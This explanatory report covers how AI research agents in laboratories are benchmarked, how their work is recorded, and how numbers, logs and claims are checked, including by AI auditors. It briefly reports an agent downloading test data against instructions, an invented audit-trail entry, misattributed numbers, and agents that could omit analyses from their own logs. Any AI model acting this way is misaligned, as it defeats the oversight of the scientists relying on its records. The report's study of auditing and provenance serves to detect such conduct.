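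Results were less favourable on *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), a benchmark of 20 research decisions taken from the records of drug-discovery and genomics laboratories. Five agents received the data the scientists had at the time and had to commit to a next step. Gamow Labs, the company behind the benchmark, graded each answer on 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria based on what the laboratory had decided.

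| Agent | Criteria passed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 40.8% | 34–48% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 40.5% | 33–49% |
| Grok 4.7 | 29.6% | 23–37% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 28.2% | 23–34% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 18.4% | 13–24% |

The agents were much better at interpreting past experiments than at choosing new ones. They passed 47% of the criteria that asked them to identify what something was, and 21% of those that asked them to choose, commit or rank. The best agent passed 9% of the criteria on experiment design. No agent passed any of the 13 criteria about which experiment should come first.

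In one task, a compound that kills cells strongly activated a set of stress-response genes within 15 minutes. That response might cause the deaths or merely accompany them, and nobody had tested which. Four of the five agents designed an experiment to find out, but ranked it second. When Reilly and colleagues added the sentence "Rank first the experiment that could tell a cause from a bystander" to the instructions, GPT-6 Astra's score on the task rose from 4 to 15 out of 20.

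In another task, on quality control, the agents had to choose between two ways of cutting DNA into pieces for sequencing, based on charts of the pieces' lengths. All five preferred the method whose chart had its main peak at the longer length, and overlooked a broad shoulder of long pieces that the reaction had failed to cut.

LabBench is small, and each agent attempted each task only once, so repeating the test could easily put either of the two tied leaders ahead. Gamow Labs reworked any task that an agent passed easily, which lowers the scores, and it treated the laboratory's actual decision as the right answer, although another choice might have been just as good. The company offers to produce tasks like these for partners, so it has a commercial interest in showing that agents need them.

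Reilly and colleagues' most useful result came from testing the hints on five decisions that every agent had got wrong. With the hints, GPT-6 Astra got all five right. They conclude that agents have the knowledge but don't reliably apply it. However, people who knew the answers wrote the hints, and each hint pointed to the evidence that mattered. The instruction about causes and bystanders is general enough to give an agent before every experiment, and a laboratory could easily test whether it helps when nobody knows the answer.

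A related question is whether agents get better at choosing experiments as results come in. Owkin's *Towards AI scientists that learn from the lab* describes the aim as an agent that decides which experiments to run, learns from each round, and gradually narrows its search to the best drug targets.

Google's results are mixed on whether one agent's notes help another. In a third test of VERID, agents used a camera to work out the composition of unknown dye mixtures, and Delley and colleagues scored their errors against a separate instrument. One agent's error rose from 247 to 307 over four rounds because it kept adding concentrated dye that overwhelmed the camera. It recognised the problem and left notes, and an agent that read them finished with an error of 58 on new mixtures. But when agents had only one round each, the one with notes did slightly worse than the one without (162 against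 142). These are single runs on different mixtures, so chance could explain much of the difference.

The aptamer agents improved greatly between the second and third rounds, but nobody ran the same number of rounds without giving them the results, or with a simpler search method. Cutts and colleagues say such comparisons are needed to show how much the agents' reasoning contributed. Another useful check would be to give one group of agents results with the strand labels shuffled. If those agents improved just as much, the gains would not have come from learning.

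## What must be recorded so that someone else can check a result?

The analysis agent in the aptamer work could explain the sticky strands only because the researchers had kept the raw counts from the control beads. Checking a finding depends on its provenance, the record of which samples, instruments, data and code produced it. Software developers built most of the tools for recording provenance, and the most detailed study of whether agents' numbers can be traced to a source covers computational work outside biology.

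### One claim, traced backwards

Suppose an agent reports that a drug raised debris uptake 1.8-fold. The drug wells had an average brightness of 1,100 units and the solvent wells 700. Cells without beads had a brightness of 200, so the analysis subtracted 200 from both averages and divided 900 by 500. Without the subtraction, the same readings would give a 1.6-fold rise. Someone who has the averages but not the code can't tell how the agent got 1.8.

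| Link | What to record | What a checker could find |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Its exact wording, and the entry in the results file that it reports | The 1.8 belongs to another drug or dose |
| Figure | The code and data that produced it | It leaves out two cultures |
| Analysis code | The code, software versions and random seeds, and every excluded well with the reason | It subtracted the cells' own glow twice |
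| Data file | The cytometer's original file | Somebody edited a reading |
| Instrument run | Time, settings, operator, and readings from the standard beads | The cytometer drifted between the two groups |
| Plate well | Plate barcode, well position, planned contents, and the robot's log | All the drug wells were on the edge |
| Reagent batch | Supplier, lot number, date opened, and any test of identity or concentration | Other experiments with this lot also failed |
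| Cell line | Donor or supplier, identity test, mycoplasma test, and when each culture was started | All the "independent" cultures came from one flask |

The record must include the data and analyses the agent discarded, as well as the run that led to the claim. If the agent ran three plates and dropped one because its positive control failed, a checker needs the data from the dropped plate, the rule for a valid plate, and evidence that the rule existed before anyone saw the drug's effect. A checker also needs the discarded analyses, because a p-value of 0.03 is much weaker evidence if the agent tried a hundred specifications.

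The agent's own decisions also need a record. Alnasir (2026), in *AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows*, points out that recording the order of steps doesn't explain why the system chose one step over another. If the agent chooses the middle dose for the next plate, for example, the record should include the model version, the data the model had at the time, the rule or threshold it applied, and the resulting choice. *Inspectable AI for Science* (2026) adds the system's settings, the prompts, the outputs and any human edits to them. If a scientist told the agent to ignore two outliers, a checker should be able to find that instruction and see what changed afterwards.

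The agent's stated reason for a choice is also worth saving, but it may not describe how the agent actually made the choice. The data the agent had read and the options it rejected are stronger evidence.

Few developers publish this much. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* examined 24 systems, most of them for computational research, and found that 83% came with code but only 38% with the random seeds or traces needed to reproduce a run. The older robot scientists in Adam's line did better because they logged hypotheses and provenance in machine-readable form.

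### Entities, activities and agents

Laboratories can exchange these records more easily if their software describes them in the same way. *PROV-DM* (2013), a widely used standard from the web standards consortium W3C, describes any history with three basic terms.

| PROV term | Meaning | In the uptake experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | A physical, digital or conceptual thing | The flask of cells, the drug batch, the plate, the data file, the figure |
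| Activity | Something that happens over time and uses or produces entities | Filling the plate, running the cytometer, analysing the file |
| Agent | Something that bears responsibility for an activity, an entity or another agent's activity | The technician, the AI agent, the laboratory |

PROV's "agent" therefore includes people and organisations as well as software.

Relations connect entities, activities and agents. The cytometer run *used* the filled plate and *generated* the data file. The analysis *used* the data file and *generated* the figure. The AI agent ran the analysis and *acted on behalf of* the laboratory, which keeps some responsibility for the outcome. The protocol is also an entity, of a type called a plan, so a checker can compare what the laboratory intended with what happened.

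Someone who doubts the 1.8 can follow these relations back to the cell line. If a batch of beads turns out to be faulty, a search can also follow them forward to every plate that used the batch and every claim that depends on those plates.

In PROV, the plate before somebody adds the drug and the plate afterwards can be separate entities, so a checker can see which one the cytometer measured. PROV also distinguishes using something from deriving a result from it. W3C gives the example of a painter who mixes a colour but never applies it to the canvas. An analysis script may open the files from four cultures and plot data from only two of them, so a list of opened files doesn't show which data the figure depends on.

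A valid PROV record can still be false. The standard allows entities to be "real or imaginary", and an agent could write a valid history of a plate that never existed.

PROV long predates experiments run by language models. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends it to cover prompts, responses, tool calls, and the model's name, provider and settings. Software around the agent records these automatically whenever the agent calls a model or uses a tool. The test case was a metal 3D printer on which an agent chooses the settings for each layer, and each choice influences the next. This resembles a closed loop in biology, where one bad reading can affect every later round. With the full history, an engineer could find the layer where an error began and everything it affected. The test was preliminary because the live connection between the printer's sensors and the simulation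 was still under development.

A history of files and steps may not show whether the evidence supports a claim. For example, it may show that a sentence in a report came from an earlier draft, but not that the sentence contradicts the data. In *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents*, Yin, Du and colleagues (2026) argue that each claim needs its own record, with links to the exact values it relies on and the result of any check. A reviewer could then list all the unsupported claims in a report without reading thousands of model calls. The reviewer could also look up what the agent had discarded, who accepted each result, and whether a later automated step had overwritten a human correction. They have not tested this design.

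### Packing everything into one folder

A description of an experiment is of little use if the files are scattered across several computers. RO-Crate (2025), short for Research Object Crate, is a specification for keeping research files together with a description of them. Any folder becomes a crate when someone adds a file called ro-crate-metadata.json, which lists the contents and describes how they relate to each other and to people, equipment and software.

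For the uptake experiment, the folder might hold the cytometer files, the plate map, the protocol, the analysis code and the figure. The metadata would give the technician's name, the model of cytometer and the drug's lot number. It can also describe the flask of cells and give the barcode of a frozen sample, so that another laboratory could request the sample and test its identity.

*Recording provenance of workflow runs with RO-Crate* (Leo, Crusoe and colleagues, 2023) adds a way to store both the plan for a computation and what happened when it ran. If the plan was to analyse eight cultures and the program loaded six, a checker can see the difference. A laboratory can choose among three levels of detail: separate programs that someone ran one after another, a whole workflow treated as a single step, or every step inside the workflow. Software for six workflow systems can already produce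 these records, which can be translated into PROV.

Leo and colleagues made only a few fields compulsory so that more systems would adopt the format. This is probably sensible, but a valid crate may lack the details a checker needs most.

Version 1.2 of the RO-Crate specification also allows a description without the files it describes (eScience Lab, *RO-Crate specification 1.2 released*, June 2025). A laboratory could use this for patient data, or for hazardous records that need restricted access.

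Developers of AI tools have started to make similar packages. *AIPOCH Open-Science* (2026) describes a research workbench that exports a session with an agent as a package that others can import. They can inspect how its files are related, but they can repeat the computation only if the package includes the inputs and the running conditions. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026) proposes replacing the paper as the main product of research with a package that links every claim to raw results. This package would also include the failed experiments and rejected hypotheses that papers usually omit. Readers often need these to judge how much an agent searched to reach a finding.

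### How later changes become visible

Suppose someone opens the data file a month later and changes a solvent reading from 700 to 600, which makes the drug look better. The edited file would look normal, but a hash makes the change detectable. A hash is a short string that a computer calculates from a file's contents. With SHA-256, a common method, the string is 64 characters long whatever the size of the file, and changing one digit in the file gives a completely different string. If the laboratory calculated and stored the hash when the cytometer wrote the file, anyone can calculate it again and compare the two. A mismatch shows that the file has changed, but not who changed it or why. The check fails if the person who edited the file could also replace the stored hash.

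Anyone can set a computer's clock back, so a timestamp is more convincing when an outside service receives the file's hash and signs it together with the time. The signature shows that the file existed by then, but not when somebody created it. If the laboratory sends the hash two days after the run, someone could have edited the readings in between.

A digital signature links a record to whoever holds a secret key. Anyone can check it with the matching public key. But if an agent can use the technician's key, its signature looks exactly like the technician's.

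An append-only log accepts new entries but doesn't let anyone edit or delete old ones. To make tampering visible, each entry can include the hash of the one before it. Suppose entry 40 records a failed plate. If someone rewrites it as a success, its hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 41. To hide the change, they would have to update the hash in entry 41, which changes entry 41's own hash, and so on to the end of the log.

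Someone with full control of the log can change an entry and recompute all the hashes that follow, or delete the last few entries. The usual defence is to send the latest hash to an outsider at regular intervals. If the outsider receives a new hash every hour, nobody can change anything older than an hour without being caught. The laboratory can still correct a mistake by adding an entry that explains it and leaving the original in place.

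An operator could still submit only the log of the best run. If an outside service numbered each run before it started, a reader who received only run 7 would know to ask about the others.

### Rules for regulated laboratories

Drug companies have kept records under rules of this kind for decades. The US rule 21 CFR Part 11 applies to electronic records that companies keep to meet Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requirements. Its central section, *Controls for closed systems* (eCFR), requires companies to validate their systems, limit access to authorised people, and keep time-stamped audit trails that a computer generates independently of the operator. These trails must cover every action that creates, modifies or deletes a record, and changes must not obscure earlier information. Inspectors must be able to obtain complete copies of the records. The section does not prescribe hashes or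 any other specific technology.

Much of this would suit an agent well. Its permissions could let it start the cytometer but not edit the data file, and the system could prevent analysis from beginning before the controls pass. Accountability is harder to transfer. Part 11 requires written policies that hold individuals responsible for whatever they sign electronically, and nobody can discipline an agent for signing a false record. A named person therefore has to take responsibility for what the agent does, and that person may be approving thousands of actions they have never looked at.

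Separate US rules on good laboratory practice cover the laboratory safety studies that companies submit to the FDA. They require a quality assurance unit that is independent of the people conducting the study. Part 11's central section concentrates on the records system, whereas this requirement also lets an independent person inspect the work.

The European Union is revising its equivalent rules for making medicines. In July 2025 the European Commission opened a consultation on a new annex on AI and on changes to the documentation chapter and the computerised systems annex, according to RAPS's *European Commission proposes on updated GMP guidelines for AI*. GMP Publishing's *EU GMP Guide* reports that the draft chapter makes "risk-based data governance" a core element, which means giving the most protection to records where an error would do the most harm. The draft also clarifies how companies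 should manage electronic records and signatures. A work plan in GMP Publishing's *EMA New Plans for the EU GMP Guide* set a target of the fourth quarter of 2026 for the computerised systems annex. Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* still describes the AI annex as a draft.

Exploratory research such as Robin's drug screen generally falls outside all these rules. Applying them in full to every early experiment would be expensive and probably wasteful, since most early ideas fail. But the independent audit trail and the ban on overwriting old entries cost little once the software exists, and would be useful in any laboratory that gives an agent control of instruments.

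### Real numbers from the wrong experiment

Good records also allow automatic checks of the numbers in an agent's report. Alfaqeeh and colleagues tried this in October 2026 on papers from the *Into the Unknown* benchmark of open computational problems. They labelled 256 numbers from 18 papers by hand and compared each with the files the agent left. Forty-five were settings or extraction errors instead of results. Of the other 211 numbers, 158 matched the right result, 47 came from the wrong source, and 6 had no source in the files.

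Of the 53 unsupported numbers, 47 (89%) existed in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. The sample deliberately included extra claims that an automatic checker had approved, and after correcting for this, Alfaqeeh and colleagues put the share at 81%. Some of the six numbers with no source came from earlier literature, and the agent may have calculated others while writing and never saved them, so the six were not necessarily invented.

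| What the paper reported | Where the number came from | What this would look like in the uptake experiment |
|---|---|---|
| The error of the proposed method | A standard deviation from another run | Reporting the variation between cultures as the rise in uptake |
| The accuracy of the proposed method | The method it was meant to beat | Reporting another drug's result |
| An average over three runs | A single run | Reporting one culture as the average of four |
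| A measure of extra computing steps | A line recording elapsed seconds | Reporting a reading from the robot's timer |

In the labelled sample, a simple search of the files for the number accepted 50 of the 53 unsupported claims, because the number appeared in them. Alfaqeeh and colleagues' automatic checker therefore also tests whether the number belongs to the result the paper describes. It uses fixed rules and no language model.

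1. The checker takes a number from the paper, along with the words around it. For a number in a table, it uses the row label, column heading and caption.
2. It searches the result files for values that round to that number. Each value has a label, such as a column heading or the text of a log line.
3. It scores how well the words in the label match the words in the paper.
4. It repeats the search with ten decoys, which are slightly different numbers in the same sentence. It certifies the claim only if the real number has a high enough score and beats every decoy.

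The score is the number of shared words divided by √(A × B), where A is the number of different words in the paper's sentence and the label combined, and B is the number in the sentence alone. Suppose the important words in the sentence are "drug", "raised", "uptake" and "fold", and the file has a value of 1.83 labelled "drug uptake fold mean". The sentence and label share three words and have five different words between them, so the score is 3/√(5 × 4), or 0.67, which is above the threshold of 0.12. The same value labelled "pump timer seconds" would score zero. For a claim of 1.8, the decoys would include 1.6 and 2.0. If the file also had a value of 2.0 with an equally good label, perhaps from another dose, the checker would not certify the claim.

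The word score is the main check against misattribution, and the decoys guard against numbers that match by coincidence. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues gave the checker numbers that they had deliberately altered, it certified 18.9% of them with the word score alone and 1.3% with the decoys added.

The checker certified 85 of the 211 labelled claims, and 78 of those were correct, a precision of 92% (95% confidence interval 84% to 97%). The team had fixed the checker's main settings before labelling any claims, which makes the figure more credible. The checker was similarly precise on papers the team had set aside, where 27 of 29 certified claims were correct. But two members of the team did the labelling, and the second labelled only 48 of the claims.

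The checker certifies only about 23% of the numbers in a typical paper, but most of the rest have the right source. In the labelled sample, 80 of the 126 claims it did not certify did. In a paper with 100 numerical results, the checker would certify about 23, of which one or two would be wrong. Of the other 77, between 44 and 55 would have the right source, which the checker had failed to confirm. Treating "not verified" as "false" would therefore reject more good numbers than bad ones.

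These misses mostly have mundane causes. Some sentences report several numbers, so only a small part of the text describes each one. Some files contain dense grids of similar results, or labels too vague to match. An agent's work is easier to verify when it writes clear labels.

The language model Claude Opus 5.5, given the same evidence, had the opposite weakness. It accepted 95% of the properly sourced claims, but it also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, compared with 7 for the checker. On the 129 claims not used for tuning, both methods accepted 52, of which 51 were correct. It makes sense to use the two together and send the claims they disagree on to a person.

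Alfaqeeh and colleagues also ran the checker on 99 papers from the benchmark. On average, it certified 76% of the numbers in GPT-6 Astra's papers (of which there were only four) and 63% in GPT-5.6 Sol's, compared with 8% to 17% for the other seven agents. Claude Opus 5.5 was at 14%, even though the benchmark's AI judge had rated its integrity about as highly as Sol's. The judge had looked at only a few headline numbers in each paper, so it might have missed problems elsewhere. Alfaqeeh and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis because confirming it would take more hand labelling.

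Their main recommendation to developers is that software should insert numbers into the report directly from the results file, so that the agent never retypes them. This should prevent most copying errors, though an agent could still insert the wrong entry. It would be just as easy in biology, where an agent could take the 1.8 from the analysis output along with the drug, dose and plate number.

### What even a perfect log would miss

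A certified number can still be wrong, because the checker tests whether the agent's files support the claim, and the agent wrote many of those files. If the agent typed 1.8 into a script that saved it under a clear label, the checker would certify that number.

Signed instrument data are harder to fake than unsigned data but can be just as misleading. If acid makes the beads in an assay glow, the instrument will record the extra brightness, and the hash will show only that the recording hasn't been changed since.

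The link between the record and the physical sample is especially weak. A barcode identifies a tube, but if somebody filled the tube from the wrong bottle, every later scan will return the wrong identity. Only measuring the contents can correct this, for example with a DNA test of the cells or a chemical analysis of the drug. Keeping a small frozen sample from each experiment would let a later checker repeat that measurement.

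An agent that writes its own log can omit an abandoned analysis or add a false audit trail, like the invented "literature correlation" in the nanoparticle procedure. A hash chain would not reveal either problem, because it only detects changes made after the log was written. Even a complete trace may be too long for a person to read, which is one reason developers are building audit agents to read traces.

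It is often impossible to rerun an agent exactly. Souza and colleagues describe agents' workflows as non-deterministic, meaning that the same starting point can lead to different steps. If an agent makes 50 decisions and would repeat each one 98% of the time, it has about a 36% chance of repeating all 50. According to Alnasir, reproducing a model's output may depend on its exact weights, its random seeds and even the hardware. A company that runs the model on its own servers may change or withdraw it, and the laboratory then can't recover the weights.

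Checking a single result does not require rerunning the agent. The analysis code that the agent wrote is ordinary software, and anyone can rerun it on the saved data. Rerunning the agent is necessary only for questions about how it behaves, as in the replay test for p-hacking, which requires the original model to be available.

### Who should control the log

The agent shouldn't control the record. A cytometer can write its file directly to storage that the agent can read but not change. The software that passes messages between the agent, the model and the robot can record every prompt and command, as Souza and colleagues' system does. The agent could still add notes about its reasoning, labelled as its own account.

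This leaves the laboratory in control of the records. It may want the drug to work, and it can delete a disappointing run before anyone else learns of it. Giving an outsider the whole log would solve that problem but could expose patient data, trade secrets or dangerous methods. As a reasonable compromise, the laboratory could keep the records while a journal, funder or archive holds the hashes and the list of run numbers. Reviewers could then inspect the full records under supervision and confirm that none had been changed or removed.

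An outside cloud laboratory that runs the experiment can keep a second record of how many plates the agent ordered and what the instruments measured. The laboratory usually has less to gain from a positive result, but its records are not fully independent because it wants to keep its customer.

A log won't include experiments that somebody ran off the record. For example, a technician could fill a few plates by hand, look at the results, and tell the agent to run only the version that worked. Comparing the log with the supplies used would catch some of these cases. If the laboratory has used ten plates and enough beads for ten, but the log contains only seven runs, someone should explain what the other three plates were used for.

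## Can other AI systems do the checking?

Agents can produce results faster than people can check them, so developers have started to use other AI systems to check them. Checking can mean any of four jobs, and AI systems do some of them much better than others.

| Job | What a checker would do in the uptake experiment | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun the analysis | Rebuild the calculation from the cytometer's file | A faulty measurement |
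| Match claims to records | Confirm that the 1.8 belongs to the right drug and dose | An error in the records themselves |
| Criticise the reasoning | Point out that all the cultures came from one flask | Anything the report leaves out |
| Design a test that could refute the claim | Propose counting the beads under a microscope | A flaw that nobody has the data to test |

The evidence comes from computational work, much of it outside biology.

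### Rerunning an analysis

Rerunning an agent's saved code is easy, but without the code, a checker has to rebuild the analysis from a written description. *PaperBenchX* (Wu, Tu and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 93 such tasks in fields from antenna design to computational biology. An agent gets a published paper, the scientific software and a description of the result to reproduce, and must submit a program that regenerates the evidence. The evaluators delete any saved outputs, run the program from scratch, and score the results against hidden criteria.

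The best of the ten agents, GPT-6 Astra, had an average score of 59%. It scored above 90%, which counted as full reproduction, on 13 of the 93 results (14%). On 71 of the results, no agent scored above 90%. The agents were better at setting up and running a simulation than at showing that its output supported the paper's claim. On one task about an optical chip, GPT-6 Astra got full marks for running the simulations but 42% for validating the result. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the agents tested, graded the criteria that needed scientific judgement, which may have favoured OpenAI's models.

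Experts had built a working solution to every task, so an agent's failure is only weak evidence that a result is not reproducible. If a claim had a 50% chance of being reproducible and GPT-6 Astra failed to reproduce it, that chance would drop only to about 46%, even if the agent never confirmed an irreproducible claim.

Only five of the tasks are in computational biology. Edison Scientific, the company behind Kosmos, has a larger biology benchmark based on 20 published studies. Agents get the raw data and a general plan, and software compares 138 of their outputs, such as tables of gene activity, with the published versions. The top model, Gemini 4 Argon, averaged 0.523 out of 1.

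### Matching claims to records

Checking a claim against a trace should be easier, because the trace usually contains the answer. Alfaqeeh and colleagues' rule-based checker checks numbers this way. An AI auditor can also check statements such as "we tested the model on separate data".

*DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system that saves its state after every step so that "audit agents" can search the record. To test these agents, the researchers took 50 claims from the system's report on classifying stars and corrupted 25 of them by inflating numbers, removing caveats, and adding checks that had never taken place. They repeated this with five different selections of claims.

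The best auditor, which ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, had an F1 score of 0.965. F1 combines the share of corrupted claims that the auditor flagged with the share of the claims it flagged that were corrupted. Flagging 24 of the 25 corrupted claims and one sound claim would give 0.96. When the auditor had only the report, its score fell to 0.268, below the 0.67 it would have got by flagging all 50 claims.

Real reports should contain far fewer false claims, which makes an auditor's warnings less reliable. Suppose an auditor catches 96% of false claims and wrongly flags 4% of sound ones. In a report with 2 false claims out of 50, it would flag about two false claims and two sound ones.

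The layout of the trace also matters. Queen and colleagues had auditors examine records from Kosmos and from an ordinary coding agent, and the auditors did worse on both. Only three of six noticed that a figure in the Kosmos report had been changed from 44.3% to 58.7%, because the summary pointed to another file for the true value. In the coding agent's report, all three auditors who checked one altered claim failed to notice that a warning had been removed, which said that the agent had chosen and tested its model on the same data. The evidence was in the trace but scattered across separate experiments.

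In a small study, eight human reviewers had an hour to find 36 planted errors in an AI-written paper about predicting the effects of protein mutations. The four with an audit agent found 3.5 errors each on average, missing about 90% of them, and the four with only the paper and code found 0.25. The second group could not use any AI tools, so an ordinary chatbot might have helped almost as much as the audit agent.

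Audits have also found unplanned errors in biology research. In a study of immune cells, the research agent had grouped genes into families by the first letters of their names, so it treated all genes starting with "CD" as related. Those letters mark proteins found on the cell surface, and many of the genes are unrelated. In the protein work, an audit agent found the round in which the research agent had downloaded the test data despite instructions not to. The team then restarted from an earlier checkpoint with tighter controls.

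Simple coded rules can also catch some errors. *OmniScientist* (2026) reports that, over 36 runs, two-thirds of the rejections by such rules concerned the choice of results, typically because a draft presented a non-significant analysis as a finding. Only one rejection concerned the source of a number.

### Criticising the reasoning

AI systems can also review a finished paper as a journal's reviewers do. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to 11 AI systems. The best, GPT-5.5, caught 71 errors, the worst caught 30, and all 11 together caught 93.

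Litvak had created all seven remaining errors by deleting information. From one paper, for example, Litvak removed the preregistration details and the statement that the authors had reported every measure, and no system flagged either omission. This weakness is serious for agents' papers, which may leave out most of the analyses the agent tried, as in Miao and colleagues' forking-paths study.

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in astrophysics and machine-learning papers. The best systems found 71% of the errors in astrophysics and 81% in machine learning. Most systems had false-positive rates below 10% on clean copies of the papers. The choice of model mattered most. Three leading models given the same instructions differed by about 50 percentage points.

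Planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* tested models from 2025 or earlier on 91 real errors serious enough to prompt corrections or retractions. No model found more than about 21% of them. Newer models would probably do better, but the later studies used planted errors, so they don't show how much better.

### POPPER and tests that could refute a claim

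*Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes POPPER, a system that designs and runs its own tests of a hypothesis. One example is the hypothesis that the gene ZAP70 regulates the production of interleukin-2, a protein that immune cells use as a signal. The null hypothesis is that ZAP70 does not regulate its production.

1. A design agent proposes a measurable implication, for example that ZAP70 is more active in tissues where interleukin-2 genes are more active. The agent can see the names of the datasets and columns but none of the data, so it can't pick a test for its result.
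2. A language model rates how relevant the test is to the hypothesis, and POPPER discards tests with low ratings.
3. An execution agent writes the code, runs the test and reports a p-value.
4. POPPER converts the p-value into an e-value and multiplies it by the e-values from earlier tests.
5. If the product reaches 10, POPPER counts the hypothesis as supported. Otherwise it designs another test, up to a maximum of five in the biology experiments.

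An e-value is a nonnegative number whose average is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. It is like the payout from a one-dollar bet against the null hypothesis. If the null hypothesis is true, the bet makes no profit on average, and neither does a series of bets that each stake the whole payout from the last. The chance of ever turning one dollar into ten is then at most 10%. POPPER can therefore use each result to decide whether to run another test and still keep its false positive rate at or below 10%.

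POPPER calculates the e-value as:

e = κ × p^(κ − 1), where κ is a fixed number between 0 and 1

If κ is 0.5, the e-value is 0.5/√p. A p-value of 0.05 gives an e-value of 2.2, and a single test needs a p-value of 0.0025 to reach 10. Two tests with p-values of 0.025 would also reach 10, because each gives an e-value of 3.16 and the two are multiplied.

| Test of the ZAP70 hypothesis | p-value | e-value | Product so far |
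|---|---|---|---|
| Does its protein bind to others in the interleukin-2 pathway? | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Does its activity match that of the pathway's genes across tissues? | 0.0088 | 5.3 | 2.67 |
| Do variants that change its activity also change the pathway's? | Test failed to run | 0.5 | 1.33 |
| Are rare variants in the gene linked to immune traits? | 0.00047 | 23 | 30.78 |

The individual e-values in the table are calculated with κ = 0.5. The published final product matches them only if POPPER gave the failed run an e-value of 0.5.

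POPPER is named after Karl Popper, the philosopher who argued that scientists should try to refute their theories, but it tries to refute the null hypothesis instead. The first prediction about ZAP70 had no support, which only halved the product. A person trying to refute the ZAP70 hypothesis might have given that result more weight.

The 10% limit also depends on the null hypothesis ruling out whatever each test looks for. The second ZAP70 test may not meet this condition. ZAP70 and many interleukin-2 pathway genes are active mainly in immune cells, so their activity could match across tissues even if ZAP70 had no effect on interleukin-2. Three of the paper's authors rated a sample of 90 proposed tests and judged 77% to be strongly implied by the hypothesis, compared with 85% for POPPER's own relevance checker.

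In experiments on genes that might regulate two immune proteins, POPPER supported 58% to 59% of true hypotheses and 8% to 9% of false ones. POPPER's support therefore multiplies the odds that a hypothesis is true by about seven, which raises a 10% chance to about 44%. Without the relevance check, POPPER supported 30% to 34% of the false hypotheses. When it ran on Claude 3.5 Haiku, it supported 78% of the false hypotheses about interleukin-2, one of the two proteins. Huang and colleagues created the false hypotheses by shuffling the data, which probably also removed misleading links like the one through immune cells, so the error rate on real data could be higher.

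Nine computational biologists did the interleukin-2 task with accuracy similar to POPPER's, but POPPER was almost ten times as fast. With so few people, the comparison could easily have missed a moderate difference in accuracy.

POPPER's method would also work with new laboratory experiments, but Huang and colleagues tested it only on existing datasets, so it could use only tests for which somebody had already collected the data. No public database is likely to show whether a particular drug makes beads glow by adding acid, so that question would still need a new experiment of the kind that Fa and Culjak recommend.

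### Checkers that decline to decide

A checker can avoid errors by rarely giving a verdict. *Propose, Critique, Falsify* describes a benchmark for teams of AI agents that propose, criticise and try to refute scientific claims, including biomedical ones. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o became too cautious when they worked this way and often answered "Uncertain", while GPT-5.4 accepted nearly every claim. Having models repeatedly refine their own work increased false discoveries in all five tested.

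The benchmark's main measure was the false discovery rate, the share of accepted claims that are false. A useless checker can score very well on this measure. Suppose four checkers each judge 100 claims, of which 50 are true.

| Checker | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | False discovery rate | Share of true claims accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts one claim | 1 | 0 | 0% | 2% |
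| Accepts 45 claims | 40 | 5 | 11% | 80% |
| Always answers "uncertain" | 0 | 0 | Undefined | 0% |
| Accepts everything | 50 | 50 | 50% | 100% |

The first checker has a false discovery rate of zero but misses 49 of the 50 true claims. The third checker's rate is undefined because it accepts no claims, which makes the rate zero divided by zero. This happened in many of the benchmark's conditions. The rate also depends on the mix of claims. GPT-5.4's rate was 75%, which any checker would get by accepting every claim in a set where three-quarters were false.

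Reporting recall, the share of true claims accepted, alongside the false discovery rate fixes most of this problem. *Controlling Uncertainty and Hallucination Risk in Multi-Agent Fact Verification* (Kostka and Chudziak, 2026) compares methods this way. With the false discovery rate limited to 2%, the paper's method had a recall of 71.7%, compared with 47.4% for simpler methods.

A checker is sometimes right to leave a claim undecided. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026) argues that an unsupported scientific conclusion can do more harm than no answer. But someone still has to deal with the undecided claims, so a checker that leaves 90 of 100 claims open saves its users very little work.

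### Shared blind spots

Suppose two checkers each miss 20% of errors. If their misses are independent, the second also misses 20% of what the first missed, so 4% of errors pass both. But if the second misses 80% of what the first missed, adding it reduces undetected errors only from 20% to 16%.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula. If the checkers miss shares p₁ and p₂ of the errors, and the correlation between their misses is ρ, then:

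share that passes both = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

For two checkers that each miss 20%, this comes to 4% plus 16% of ρ.

| Correlation between misses | Errors that pass both |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4% |
| 0.26 | 8.2% |
| 0.36 | 9.8% |
| 0.75 | 16% |
| 1 | 20% |

Using models from different developers may not help much. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open models judge simple true-or-false statements, and read the models' judgements from their internal activity. With one method of reading that activity, the average correlation was 0.36 between models from the same family and 0.26 between models from different families. Both models in a pair accepted 9.8% of false statements when they came from the same family, and 8.9% when they came from different families. With another method, mixed pairs did slightly worse than same-family pairs (8.9% against 8.4%).

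A more accurate second checker would help more. In the example above, 6.3% of errors would pass both checkers if the second missed 10% instead of 20% and the correlation stayed at 0.36. However, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models also tend to make more of the same mistakes.

Large panels have the same problem. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences were logically related. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, so the nine votes carried about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with an expected 99.99% if their errors had been independent. Adding more models with the same correlation would never raise the total above 2.6 independent votes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*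 (2026), the votes of ten AI judges on a different task carried about as much information as 3.5 independent ones.

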